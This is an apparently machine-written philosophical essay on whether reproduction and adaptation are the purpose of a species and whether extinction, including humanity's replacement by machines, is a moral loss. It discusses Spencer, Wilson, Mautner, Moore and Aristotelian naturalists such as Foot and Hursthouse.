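# Whether reproduction and adaptation are the purpose of a species, and whether its continuation has moral value

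## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of biology ask in what sense, if any, living things have purposes. Moral philosophers ask whether it is bad when a species dies out, and if so why. Both questions arise in an argument that some people find natural: a species exists to reproduce and adapt, so its extinction is a failure as well as an ending. They apply this argument to human beings as well as to tigers and tree frogs. Philosophers paid little sustained attention to possible human extinction until about twenty years ago.

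1. The purpose of a species is to reproduce and adapt.
2. What fulfils a thing's purpose is good, and what defeats it is a loss.
3. So the continuation of a species is good, and its extinction is a moral loss.

Suppose people build artificial successors, meaning non-biological beings that take the place of humans. The machines build further machines, and after some generations no humans remain. One person who accepts that the purpose of a species is to reproduce and adapt will say that *Homo sapiens* has failed at its purpose because it has stopped reproducing. Another will reply that to adapt is to change as conditions change, and that the machines are the latest change. On this reading, the lineage (the line of ancestors and descendants connected by reproduction or copying) continues in a new material, and the purpose is fulfilled.

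Both people accept all three steps but reach opposite verdicts on the same event. They disagree about whether the purpose belongs to the biological species or to a longer lineage that includes it, and about whether a manufactured thing can be a descendant. Much of the difficulty comes from the words, starting with "purpose."

### Natural selection and the senses of "purpose"

Organisms in a population differ, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. When inherited differences affect how many offspring organisms leave, the variants that leave more become more common over the generations. This process is called natural selection. Fitness is the number of offspring an organism is expected to leave, or the number of copies a gene is expected to leave, relative to rivals. The sickle-cell gene is a standard example. A person with one copy is less likely to die of malaria, so in malarial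 regions carriers left more children and the gene spread. Their resistance is an adaptation, a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. Biologists also use "adaptation" for the process by which such traits spread. A person with two copies has sickle-cell disease, and where there is no malaria the gene does harm without this benefit. Fitness therefore depends on the environment. Because fitness is relative, a gene can increase its share of a population while the population shrinks.

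Before Darwin, the leading explanation for why creatures suit their surroundings so well was that a benevolent Creator had designed them to. William Paley gave the most influential version of this argument in 1802. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) credits Darwin with an explanation that needs no designer, but records that his contemporaries disagreed about whether he had removed purpose from biology or restored it. Part of the difficulty is that "purpose" has at least three meanings.

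The purpose of a body part is its function. William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood through the arteries. A part can also have useful effects that are not its function, as when a nose holds up glasses. A function sets a standard that the part can fail to meet, which is why a doctor can say that a heart is malfunctioning. Philosophers disagree about what makes an effect a function. According to the selected-effect theory, a trait's function is the effect for which past selection favoured the trait.

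An agent's purpose is its goal, which is what it acts to bring about. A traveller hurrying to the station has the goal of getting there. Some theorists have extended this sense to systems that make no plans. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues analysed goal-directed behaviour in animals and machines as control by negative feedback, in which a system registers how far it is from a target state and acts to reduce the gap. A mammal keeps its body temperature steady in this way, and a thermostat does the same for a room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this account has since fallen out of favour, though newer theories of self-maintaining systems build on it.

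The purpose of an activity can also mean its point, or what makes it worth doing. Someone who has done a job competently for twenty years might ask what its purpose was. They already know the function of the post and the goals of the employer, and are asking whether the work was worth twenty years.

A thing can have a function or a goal without having a point. The malaria parasite has structures whose function is to get it into red blood cells, and a burglar has the goal of stealing, but nobody concludes from this that the invasion or the theft is worthwhile. Step 1 of the argument is plausible because of biology, where "purpose" means function or goal, but step 2 sounds most obviously true when "purpose" means point. If the word changes meaning between the two steps, the conclusion does not follow.

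A defender could repair this by showing either that the existence of a species has a point beyond the functions of its members' organs, or that fulfilling a function is itself a kind of good. Aristotelian moral philosophers hold roughly the second view about individual organisms. Either repair must also deal with a difference of scale. The heart has its function as part of a body. A species of bee may have a similar role in a meadow, but that role is pollination, which is not the purpose given in step 1.

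### What a species is

Many textbooks define a species as a group of populations whose members can breed with one another. This definition works badly for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, and for fossil organisms, whose breeding nobody can observe. It is more useful here to define a species more broadly, as a population or set of populations linked by descent.

This leaves open what sort of thing a species is. On an old view, it is a class, a collection of things that share some defining property. Gold is a class in this sense, because any atom with 79 protons is a gold atom, wherever and whenever it occurs. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, meaning one particular thing with a place in history, a beginning and an end. On their view, a tiger is part of its species much as a cell is part of the tiger.

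One good reason for this view is that species evolve, whereas the definition of gold stays the same. Another is that no trait seems to be shared by all tigers and absent from all other animals; a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger because its parents were tigers. On this view, if striped cats exactly like tigers evolved on a distant planet, they would not be tigers, and if tigers died out here, later lookalikes would not bring the species back. Many biologists and philosophers accept the thesis. Others, such as the philosopher Richard Boyd, treat a species as a natural kind united by a cluster of traits that commonly occur together, none of them essential.

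If Ghiselin and Hull are right that species are individuals, a species can literally end, and the end is permanent. This helps the argument less than it may seem to, because an individual need not have a purpose or a welfare. The river Thames is an individual and has neither. On the same view, a robot with human memories and manners would not belong to *Homo sapiens* just because it resembled humans, however closely. Anyone who counts it as a continuation of the species has to argue that building something is a way of having descendants.

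### Loss, and the kinds of extinction

Step 3 describes extinction as a moral loss, which could mean several things. A thing has instrumental value for what it brings about, as a vaccine does, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns's paper on the meaning of that word, takes this definition of final value from the philosopher Johann Frick. One of her examples is the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can value and want to preserve without wanting more sphinxes.

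A thing has moral standing when its own good must count in our decisions about what to do. A dog has moral standing on most views, since kicking it is bad for the dog. The Sphinx has none, even if it has final value, because erosion is not bad for it in that way. The extinction of a species might therefore deprive other creatures of something useful, remove something valuable for its own sake, or harm the species itself. The last is possible only if a species has a good of its own, which philosophers who accept the other two possibilities often deny.

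"Extinction" also needs to be divided into types. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, counts at least six that humanity could undergo, and defines two of the most important in an article for *Salon* (2023). Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of a species, whether or not it leaves successors. Final extinction is the permanent disappearance of a species that leaves none. The dodo, which died out on Mauritius in the seventeenth century, underwent both, since no later species descends from it. *Homo sapiens* would undergo terminal but not final extinction if it died out after building machines that took its place. Usage varies, even within Torres's own writing. In a comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a survey invitation, Torres made the absence of successors part of the meaning of "terminal".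 The *Salon* definitions are more useful because they distinguish a species' disappearance from its lack of successors, and replacement by machines would involve only the first.

Phyletic extinction is the end of a species through its gradual change into another. Many palaeontologists think that *Bison antiquus*, a large bison of Ice Age North America, ended this way, changing over thousands of years into the bison that live there now. This can happen without a catastrophe or any generation failing to breed. Where the old species ends is partly a matter of convention. Recently Extinct Species' *Defining Extinction* calls the boundary largely arbitrary and leaves taxonomists to decide how many diagnostic traits a population can lose before it counts as a new species. Some biologists would treat a lineage that never branched as a single species throughout, just as a child who becomes an adult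 is still the same person.

Phyletic extinction is a problem for the argument even without machines. According to step 1, the purpose of a species is partly to adapt. But a species that adapts for long enough becomes a different species and so, on the usual way of counting, goes extinct. By step 2 this outcome is good, because it fulfils the purpose, but by step 3 it is a moral loss. The defender can avoid this conflict by assigning the purpose to the lineage, which survives the change. That works for the bison, but it also helps the person who welcomes the machines, because the defender has now conceded that the end of a species is no loss as long as the right sort of thing comes next.

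Torres also distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which a species disappears, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. Two people may agree that it would be terrible if a pandemic killed everyone. One may be thinking only of the suffering and the billions of lives cut short, which are part of Going Extinct. The other may think that the lasting absence of human beings would also be bad, and perhaps worse.

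To tell these apart, we can imagine that everyone freely decides to have no children and the last generation dies comfortably of old age. This removes almost everything dreadful about Going Extinct, while Being Extinct is the same as it was after the pandemic. Moral philosophers disagree sharply about whether anything bad is left. The three-step argument implies that something is, because extinction defeats the purpose of the species, however gently people bring it about.

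### Who counts as human

When people discuss the extinction of humanity in particular, they often do not mean the same thing by "humanity". The plainest definition is biological: humanity is *Homo sapiens*, and it ends when the last member of the species dies, as the dodo did. Several of the philosophers who have written most about preventing human extinction use wider ones. Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to establish the study of threats to humanity's survival, defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which argues that effects on the far future matter most in our present decisions, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* together with any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if these belong to another species or are not biological at all. (By "moral status" they mean roughly what "moral standing"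 means above, with the addition that it comes in degrees.)

A suitable machine is human under either of these definitions, a result Finneron-Burns rejects. She takes humanity to consist of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so it could end if machines carried on the culture without the bodies, or if the bodies lived on without reason. Her example of the second is a virus that destroys everyone's ability to think. Whether humanity has ended in such cases depends on the definition.

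| What happens | *Homo sapiens* only | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious machines replace all humans | Humanity ends | Humanity survives | Humanity survives, if the machines are descendants of comparable moral status | Humanity ends |
| Intelligent machines without moral status replace all humans | Humanity ends | Humanity survives, by the letter of the definition | Humanity ends | Humanity ends |
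| A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason | Humanity survives | Humanity probably ends | Humanity survives | Humanity ends |

Survival in Bostrom's sense does not guarantee that things have gone well. He would count a future in which a few people barely subsist in misery as an existential catastrophe, even though intelligent life continues. But he denies that the boundary of a biological species marks anything we have reason to value. Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who insists on human bodies must explain why bodies matter. Her explanation, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is that it may matter to us that our own kind does these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

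The choice of definition also affects how much seems to be at stake. Greaves and MacAskill quote estimates of how many lives the future could hold if civilisation spreads across the Milky Way: about 10<sup>36</sup> if digital life is impossible, and about 10<sup>45</sup>, a billion times as many, if it is possible. Someone who uses "human" only for *Homo sapiens* would not count most of the lives in the larger estimate as human.

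Two people can therefore both say that we must avoid human extinction and want incompatible things. One wants members of *Homo sapiens* to exist in ten thousand years, while the other wants thinking, feeling beings that descend from us in some broad sense, and would count a world of conscious machines as humanity's survival. They could work together against pandemics and nuclear war for years and notice their disagreement only when someone proposed building such machines.

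## The view that living things exist to perpetuate life

People who want humanity to survive need a reason, whichever meaning of "humanity" they have in mind. One reason is that living things exist to perpetuate life. Several thinkers have built an ethics on this idea, though they disagree about what should continue: happy creatures, human genes, or anything made of cells.

### Spencer and the amount of life

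Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", made the best-known early attempt to defend this view in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and thought the adjustment improved from simple creatures to complex ones. A microscopic pond creature swims at random until it bumps into food or something eats it. An octopus hunts, hides and squirts ink at its enemies. A cod has to lay a million eggs for two to reach breeding age, because it finds food and escapes danger largely by luck, while an elephant does both well. Spencer argued that better-adjusted conduct produces more life, which he measured by multiplying the length of a life by its breadth, since an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish but do far less.

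He then looked at how people use the words "good" and "bad". They call a knife good if it cuts well and an umbrella bad if it lets in the rain. He argued that they also judge conduct by how well it serves certain ends: staying alive, raising children, and helping others to live fully or at least not preventing them. In his view, evolution has tended towards conduct that achieves all of these together, so the conduct we call good is also more evolved. Spencer thought that the highest form of conduct was possible only in a permanently peaceful society, because predators and conquerors live by destroying other lives.

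Spencer thought that prolonging life is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain. He wrote that people who praise conduct for prolonging life are assuming that it does, and that if life brought more misery, we should blame people for prolonging it. He compared moralists who forget this to a miser, who starts by wanting money for what it buys and ends by wanting the money itself. On his view, someone who values the continuation of life regardless of how it feels to live it makes the same mistake.

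Spencer expected life and pleasure to go together, because animals that enjoyed what harmed them would have died out. This is a fair generalisation, though it has many exceptions, such as heroin. His notion of "more evolved" conduct is harder to defend. He ranked living things from lower to higher and placed "civilised" peoples above "savage" ones, but natural selection provides no basis for such a ranking. Bacteria have been evolving for as long as elephants have, and they reproduce very successfully.

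### Wilson and the common pool of genes

A century later the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson proposed an evolutionary ethic without Spencer's ladder. In *On Human Nature* (1978) he suggested that people should treat the survival of human genes, as a common pool passed down the generations, as a cardinal value. He suggested the same for the diversity of that pool. Wilson explained much of the biology behind the proposal in *Comparative Social Theory* (1979), a lecture at the University of Michigan.

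Each child inherits half of each parent's genes, so a person gets, on average, about a thousandth of their genes from any one ancestor ten generations back. After hundreds of generations, a large fraction of humanity will be related to a person alive today to roughly the same tiny degree. Someone who cares about the distant future of their own genes therefore has only the shared human gene pool to protect, because they will have no separate family line. For this reason Wilson called philanthropy "good biology".

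If I am related to everyone in the distant future by the same minute amount, that could justify indifference to them all as well as it justifies equal concern. Wilson agreed that the wider concern does not come naturally. He thought that selection had shaped people to look ahead a few generations at most, and that only education and reflection take them further. So reflective people would have to adopt the gene pool as a value, since having evolved does not commit them to it.

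Wilson also saw that his longer view has disturbing results. He imagined a brutal dictator who impoverishes his people, hoards the country's resources for selfish reasons, and so unintentionally leaves a rich environment to a smaller population. In Wilson's view, the dictator has raised his people's long-term genetic and cultural fitness. Most readers will take this as a sign that long-term fitness and goodness differ.

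### Mautner's duty to seed other planets

In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), the chemist Michael Mautner argued for a duty to all life that reproduces through genes and proteins, human or not. He called this position biotic ethics. His argument has six steps.

1. All organisms behave as if they were deliberately pursuing survival and propagation.
2. If two phenomena are identical in everything we can observe, they are identical in fact.
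3. So the effective purpose of life is survival and propagation.
4. Humans are living beings and share this purpose, so the human purpose is to safeguard and propagate life.
5. Acts that secure life are therefore good, and acts that threaten it are evil.
6. Life may exist nowhere but on Earth, and it cannot last for ever in this solar system. So people ought to seed other solar systems with it.

Mautner proposes using solar sails to send capsules of microbes, and perhaps hardy spores and the cysts of microscopic animals, to young planetary systems where advanced life is unlikely to have started. Targeting a few hundred systems would leave hundreds of billions of stars untouched. He would measure success in kilogram-years, where one kilogram-year is a kilogram of living matter existing for one year. He estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids of our solar system could support 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>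 kilograms of life, or 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilogram-years over the Sun's remaining five billion years.

Mautner's argument relies largely on the idea that two things are identical if observations of them match. He models this idea on the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in physics and on Alan Turing's test of a machine's intelligence through conversation. But a river behaves as if it were seeking the sea, and nobody infers that rivers have a purpose we could help them fulfil. Mautner grants that organisms need not plan anything consciously, so he has shown at most that life has a purpose in the sense that a thermostat has one.

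We also observe organisms propagating only their own kind, not life in general as Mautner's argument requires. A tuberculosis bacterium makes more tuberculosis bacteria, often harming its host, and does nothing for life in general. Mautner answers that all life is one family. Every known cell uses nearly the same genetic code, all life on Earth appears to have a common ancestor, and we feel closer to a cactus than to a rock. These are good reasons for a person to feel kinship with other organisms, but they are not evidence that the bacterium works to perpetuate other forms of life.

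Human behaviour is a further difficulty, because people do not seem intent on propagation. Hundreds of millions use contraception, and in more than half of the world's countries women now have fewer children on average than are needed to keep the population steady. If we infer the purpose of human beings from their observed behaviour, as Mautner recommends, propagation would be one purpose among many, and for some people it would not be a purpose at all.

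His ethics is also demanding in practice. He regards any danger to all life as an infinite risk, so no finite benefit could justify even a small chance of it. Almost any sacrifice of living people would then be acceptable if it made the end of all life slightly less likely. He says the quality of future life matters too, but kilogram-years do not measure it. Spencer would have asked whether the animals that evolved on the seeded planets would be glad to be alive.

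### From fact to value

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals often move from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. This is called the is–ought gap. For example, most of us conclude from "arsenic is poisonous" that we ought to keep it out of food, but only because we also believe that we ought not to kill people. A poisoner accepts the same fact and treats it as a reason to use arsenic.

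Mautner crosses this gap when he moves from what living things tend to do to what is good and evil. He could still be right, but Hume's point shows that he needs a moral premise, that fulfilling life's purpose is good, and more biology will not supply it. Mautner partly concedes this when he writes that "all ethics are subjective" and that science can only give them rational foundations. If so, someone who does not already value the spread of life can accept all his science and feel no duty to launch microbes.

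Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who did most to defend Darwin in public, attacked the moral premise in his Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893). He observed that a thief and a murderer follow nature as much as a philanthropist does, so following nature cannot be what makes the philanthropist better. He called the struggle for existence the cosmic process and concluded that society's ethical progress depends on "combating" it.

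The Spectator objected within days that evolution had shaped moral and social obligations as surely as the falcon's beak, and that Huxley's "combating" could only mean "modifying". That summer, Leslie Stephen wrote in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* that he feared humanity would probably lose if it really were at war with the universe. The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898) that Huxley himself had not meant the opposition to be so complete. In Dewey's own view, a gardener who weeds a flower bed is using one part of nature to change another.

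The critics were right that sympathy has an evolutionary history, just as aggression does. But this does not help anyone derive an ethic from evolution. If evolution produced both tendencies, that origin gives us no reason to encourage one over the other.

G. E. Moore made a different objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903), with Spencer as one of his main examples. He argued that goodness is not the same thing as any natural property, such as being highly evolved, pleasant or conducive to life. Someone who knows that an act is highly evolved can still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas someone who knows that a man is a bachelor and asks whether he is unmarried has not understood the word. Moore thought that the question of goodness stays open in this way for every natural property. This is the open-question argument, and Moore called the mistake of equating goodness with such a property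 the naturalistic fallacy. He thought that this mistake had ruined most earlier moral philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* attributes much of the book's influence to the vigour with which he made that charge.

Moore acknowledged that Spencer might not equate the better with the more evolved. Spencer seems to do so when he says that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative, but elsewhere he says plainly that the good is the pleasurable. If the good is the pleasurable, evolution is at most a rough guide to it, and only if more evolved conduct is on the whole more pleasant, which Moore thought extremely hard to prove.

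Many philosophers now think that the open-question argument proves less than Moore believed. Before modern chemistry, people could sensibly ask whether water was H<sub>2</sub>O, even though it was. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still pick out the same thing, so goodness might turn out to be whatever perpetuates life. But chemists established that water is H<sub>2</sub>O by showing that its composition explains how it boils, freezes and dissolves salt. A defender of evolutionary ethics would similarly have to show that the perpetuation of life accounts for our firmest judgements about what is good. The tuberculosis bacterium and Wilson's dictator suggest that it does not.

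### Modern defences

In "A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics" (1986), the historian of science Robert Richards argued that evolution has made humans into animals that care about the good of their community. He concluded that they ought to do so, because this is what people mean by acting morally. To Hume's objection that facts alone cannot establish what people ought to do, Richards replied that every moral theory is ultimately justified by facts about what people accept on reflection, so a theory based on facts about human evolution is no worse off than its rivals.

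This leads to an attractive morality, but evolution does little to justify it. Humans probably also evolved tendencies to distrust strangers and to fight over territory. Richards sets these aside because they are not what we mean by "moral", so he picks out altruism by the meaning of the word, and evolution only explains why people are capable of it. His argument also doesn't lead to a duty to perpetuate the species, because a community could care deeply for its members and still decide to be the last generation.

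Wilson offered a bolder defence, claiming that the naturalistic fallacy is "much less a fallacy than previously supposed" because our evolved moral feelings are the only guides we have. He imagined a civilisation of large, intelligent termites whose philosophers find it self-evident that the sick should offer themselves to be eaten and that workers should not reproduce. He thought human morality is just as particular to our species. But he did not want people simply to obey it, because he thought some evolved tendencies, including hostility to outsiders and "unfettered reproduction", have become dangerous since the rise of the modern state. He compared our moral feelings to a musical instrument, on which we should stress some parts and mute others.

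Wilson acknowledged the dilemma that we must choose among our innate feelings by standards that come from those same feelings. But people reason in this way all the time, as when someone's sense of fairness leads them to resist a prejudice. The difficulty for Wilson is that concern for the survival of the gene pool is not obviously among those feelings. Selection favoured parents' love for their children because it helped to spread genes, but that love is for the children rather than for the gene pool.

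At other times Wilson seemed to give up on moral truth altogether. *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson*, in The New Atlantis, points out that in 1986 he and the philosopher Michael Ruse argued that our genes have "deceived" us into thinking that morality binds us objectively. If they are right, no duty binds us objectively, including a duty to preserve the gene pool.

Others have found a more modest use for Wilson's work. Christianity Today's *Evolution and Ethics* recommends it to Christians as support for natural law, the doctrine that moral rules rest on human nature. In *E. O. Wilson as Moralist*, the theologian Stephen Pope finds Wilson's ethics incomplete but warns moral theorists not to ignore the tendencies Wilson described. Both positions are compatible with the criticisms above. Most parents would not follow a morality that asked them to care no more for their own children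 than for strangers', and it is useful to know why. Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition, such as Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, also base their standard on the nature of living things, but they find it in how each kind of creature lives, not in the spread of its genes.

### The donor and the doctor

Almost nobody believes that a man who fathers three thousand children through sperm donation and never meets any of them has lived far better than a childless doctor who spends forty years treating sick children. Yet this follows if reproduction is the purpose of a human life and a life goes better the more fully it achieves its purpose.

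One possible reply is that the donor succeeded only in a biological sense, and that this kind of success need not be good. That is true, but it abandons the claim that fulfilling a biological purpose makes a life good. Another reply is that the purpose belongs to humanity as a whole, and that the doctor served it better because many of the children she saved will have children of their own. This correctly ranks the doctor above the donor, but for the wrong reason. If she had instead worked in a hospice, easing the last weeks of people in their eighties, she would have done nothing to continue the species, and her life would have been no worse.

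Wilson could make the stronger reply that three thousand half-siblings do nothing for his cardinal values, the survival and diversity of the common gene pool. They make one man's genes more common at the expense of other people's. If they live in the same country, some may also have children together without knowing they are related, which raises the risk of inherited disease. With more than eight billion people alive, humanity does not need the donor's help to survive. If a catastrophe had left only two hundred people, having children might be among the most valuable things any of them could do.

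This reply seems right, but it replaces the claim that the purpose of each human life is to reproduce. The new claim is that humanity should continue, and that individuals have reason to reproduce when its continuation depends on them. Someone could accept this without any theory of biological purpose, for instance because they think human lives are usually worth living. So the theory of purpose no longer explains why humanity should continue, as it was meant to.

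### When reproduction and adaptation conflict

Reproduction and adaptation, often named together as the purpose of a species, conflict even at the level of copying genes. If parents always copied their genes perfectly, no new variants would appear, and selection would eventually have no variation left to act on. Human parents pass on roughly sixty or seventy new mutations to each child. Too many errors are just as bad. If a virus with a genome of 10,000 letters miscopies one letter in 10,000, about 37 per cent of its copies are perfect, since 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> is about 0.37. If it miscopies one in 1,000, only about one copy in 22,000 is perfect, and a successful type soon disappears among its own mutants. A lineage needs some accuracy and some change to last, and over a long enough time the changes add up.

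The bison of the Ice Age have already shown that a species can end by adapting. Mautner's plans for humans in space make the same point about us. He suggests that our descendants might borrow genes from a bacterium that resists radiation, grow organs that feed on sunlight, develop limbs for solar sailing and live for thousands of years. Each change would help them to survive, and together they would leave nobody whom a biologist today would call *Homo sapiens*. Mautner does not count this as extinction, provided that our genes live on in the "post-humans". If robots replaced us, on the other hand, he says that biological life would be gone. (Whether a machine could be a descendant is a separate question.)

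Mautner has in effect chosen adaptation over preservation. His ethics gives no reason to keep *Homo sapiens* going once a better propagator of life is available, and he says it would support further human evolution on those terms. So the view that the end of our species would be a loss in itself does not follow from his ethics.

One could instead treat adaptation as only a means, valuable so far as it helps a species keep reproducing its own kind. But then the earlier human populations that became *Homo sapiens* would count as failures because they evolved into us, and it would be strange for us to regret that. Both positions are coherent, but facts about evolution do not favour either, partly because it is doubtful that selection acts for the good of species at all.

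### Rebelling against one's genes

Even if our genes did have a purpose for us, we could decline to serve it. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" built by their genes, but he also argued that humans, alone among living things, can rebel against their genes. Contraception is an everyday example. Sexual desire spread because it led to offspring, but people who use contraception can satisfy the desire without having children.

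The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He compared genes to engineers who send a rover to Mars. Radio signals take so long to arrive that the engineers cannot steer the rover around each rock, so they have to build it to make its own decisions. Similarly, genes help build a brain years before it meets most of the situations it will have to deal with. In simple animals, they produce fixed responses. In humans, they have produced a brain that can pursue general goals and reflect on them, and it may settle on goals that do nothing for the genes. When people's own goals conflict with what would spread their genes, Stanovich thinks they should put their own goals first. He adds that they should examine the goals they pick up from their culture, because an idea can spread without doing its believers any good.

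Talk of what genes want is a metaphor. A gene has no welfare, so it is not harmed when copies of it stop being made. A woman who decides against having children therefore does not wrong her genes, though she may disappoint her parents.

Wilson doubted that such a rebellion could go very far. "The genes hold culture on a leash", he wrote, and he predicted that if a culture led its members into celibacy, selection would favour any inherited tendency to resist it. That selection may be slow. By his estimates, moderate selection needs at least two or three hundred years to replace one gene with another throughout a human population, and complex patterns of behaviour take far longer to evolve. Effective contraception has been widely available for only a few generations. Still, he may be right about the long run, since people who want children tend to leave more descendants than those who don't,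 and some of that difference is probably heritable.

Mautner bases advice on a similar prediction. He says that species that try to propagate life will survive and those that do not will perish, so we must always teach people to value propagation. This advice is useful only to people who already want life to go on. The Shakers, a Christian sect that has practised celibacy since the eighteenth century, had several thousand members in the United States before the Civil War and now have only a handful. Their decline is good evidence that a community without births must keep finding converts to survive, but it has no bearing on whether the Shakers lived well.

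## The Aristotelian view that each kind of living thing sets its own standard

Philosophers who follow Aristotle judge each living thing by the standard of its own kind, whereas Spencer, Wilson and Mautner each proposed a single measure for all living things, or at least for all human beings. For example, deep roots make an oak a good oak, but a wolf is no worse for lacking them. On this view, reproduction is part of the life of almost every kind, but how much it matters depends on the kind.

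### Why living things reproduce, according to Aristotle

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle used "soul" for whatever makes a body alive, so plants have souls too. The most basic sort of soul is the power to take in food and reproduce. He wrote that the most natural act for any living thing is to produce another like itself, provided it is mature, unmutilated and not of a kind that arises spontaneously, as he believed eels did from mud. He thought living things do this in order to "partake in the eternal and divine" as far as their nature allows. A horse cannot live for ever, but by leaving a foal it continues in another individual of the same kind.

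Aristotle distinguished the end that an act achieves from the being that benefits from it. For him, the end of reproduction is a share in the eternal, and the being that benefits seems to be the individual animal. A horse, for example, comes as close to permanence as it can by reproducing. His view therefore doesn't require animals to breed for the good of their species. It also avoids Mautner's difficulty with the tuberculosis bacterium, because Aristotle claims only that each living thing makes more of its own kind.

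Aristotle's explanation of reproduction depends on two further beliefs. He thought that the kinds of animals had always existed and always would, so a horse that has a foal takes part in an endless series. He also held, in *Generation of Animals*, that being is better than not being and living better than not living. Fossil evidence has refuted the first belief, since most of the species that ever lived are extinct. The second is a claim about value, which modern evolutionary theory does not need.

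Even Aristotle did not consider reproduction the main purpose of a human life. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he set aside nutrition and growth, which people share with plants, and looked for the human good in the activity of reason.

### How a description becomes a standard

The modern theory begins with the way people describe living things. The narrator of a wildlife film says that the wolf hunts in packs, or that hawksbill turtle hatchlings find the sea by moonlight. Michael Thompson, in *The Representation of Life* (1995), called such statements natural-historical judgements. A lone wolf would refute "all wolves hunt in packs", and a survey could refute "most wolves hunt in packs", but neither would refute "the wolf hunts in packs". *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon* (Woodcock, 2018) repeats one of Thompson's examples, an umbrella jellyfish with 140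 tentacles. That can be the right description even if the average has never been exactly 140, and even though hundreds of eggs die for each one that grows up.

The judgements about a kind together describe its life form, or characteristic way of living. Thompson argued that we cannot even see what an organism is doing without some grasp of its life form. Cell division, for instance, is reproduction in a bacterium but growth or repair in a child's finger, and we cannot tell which it is from the dividing cell alone.

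We get a standard by combining a judgement about the kind with a fact about one member. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* (Lott, 2018) gives the example of Annie, an Asian elephant with three legs. The Asian elephant has four legs, so Annie is defective in that respect. She would still be defective if a disease had left every living elephant with three legs.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot built a theory of morality on this idea in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She added that the absence of a feature counts as a defect only if the feature plays a part in the life of the kind. If the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for the bird, a blue tit without one is unusual but not defective. A peacock with a drab tail is defective because the tail attracts mates. In the Philosophy Experiments interview *The Natural*, she explained natural goodness as "what any living thing needs for its particular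 life".

A defect need not harm the animal that has it. Levy (2009) cites two of Foot's examples: a wolf that eats with the pack without joining the hunt, and a honeybee that finds nectar but does not dance to tell the others where it is. Both animals may thrive. A good animal can also come to harm, as when the swiftest deer runs ahead of the herd and into a hunter's trap. Lott points out that the trap is bad for the deer because it stops the deer from running, grazing and doing the other things that make up a deer's life. An animal's life form therefore also determines what benefits or harms it.

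### From the wolf to the human will

Foot uses the free-riding wolf to introduce her account of morality. Human beings depend on one another even more than wolves do. Children need years of care, and adults need to make agreements that people will keep even when nobody is watching. Foot took from Elizabeth Anscombe the idea that something can be necessary because a good depends on it, and promising is necessary to human life in this way. Foot concludes that someone who breaks promises whenever it is convenient is defective as a human being, much as the free-rider is defective as a wolf.

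The comparison is limited because people act for reasons, whereas a wolf does not weigh up whether to hunt. Foot placed moral defect in the will, meaning how someone recognises reasons and acts on them. Her example was the explorer Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a Malay servant never to photograph him. One day, while the man was asleep, Maclay badly wanted a picture for his research. The servant would never have known, but Maclay kept his word. Foot thought he had a good reason to do so, and that anyone who could see no such reason would be failing at practical reasoning, which is part of the human way of life.

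Rosalind Hursthouse gave a fuller account of the standard in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She argued that we evaluate a plant by how well its parts and operations serve two ends, its own survival and the continuance of its species. Animals that can feel have a third end, which is to be free from pain and to have the enjoyments characteristic of their kind. Social animals have a fourth, the good functioning of the group. A bee that stings an intruder and dies is still a good bee, because it serves the group even though it does not survive.

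Hursthouse judged human character traits by whether they serve the four ends. Courage and honesty easily meet this standard. She was less sure about strictly impartial benevolence, which would have parents care no more for their own children than for anyone else's, because children seem to need parents who are specifically attached to them. The continuance of the species therefore counts in her ethics as one of four considerations. She also thought that reason changes how people pursue all four ends, since we can ask whether our usual way of doing something is good and change it if it isn't.

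Foot denied that this view makes people defective simply for not having children, though she drew a distinction that has caused offence. "Lack of capacity to reproduce is a defect in a human being", she wrote, but the choice to remain childless or celibate is not. She argued that human good differs from the good of plants and animals. Bringing up children is one great good in human life, and its value has to do with love and family ties that other animals do not have. Demanding work or some other good can give a person reason to forgo it. On this view, the childless doctor in the earlier example has lived well.

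In an earlier paper, *Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel* (2006), Woodcock complains that Foot seemed unaware of how her remark about incapacity would strike people who cannot have children. Her theory does at least treat infertility as a defect like short-sightedness, with no bearing on whether someone is a good person.

### Objections from human nature and from biology

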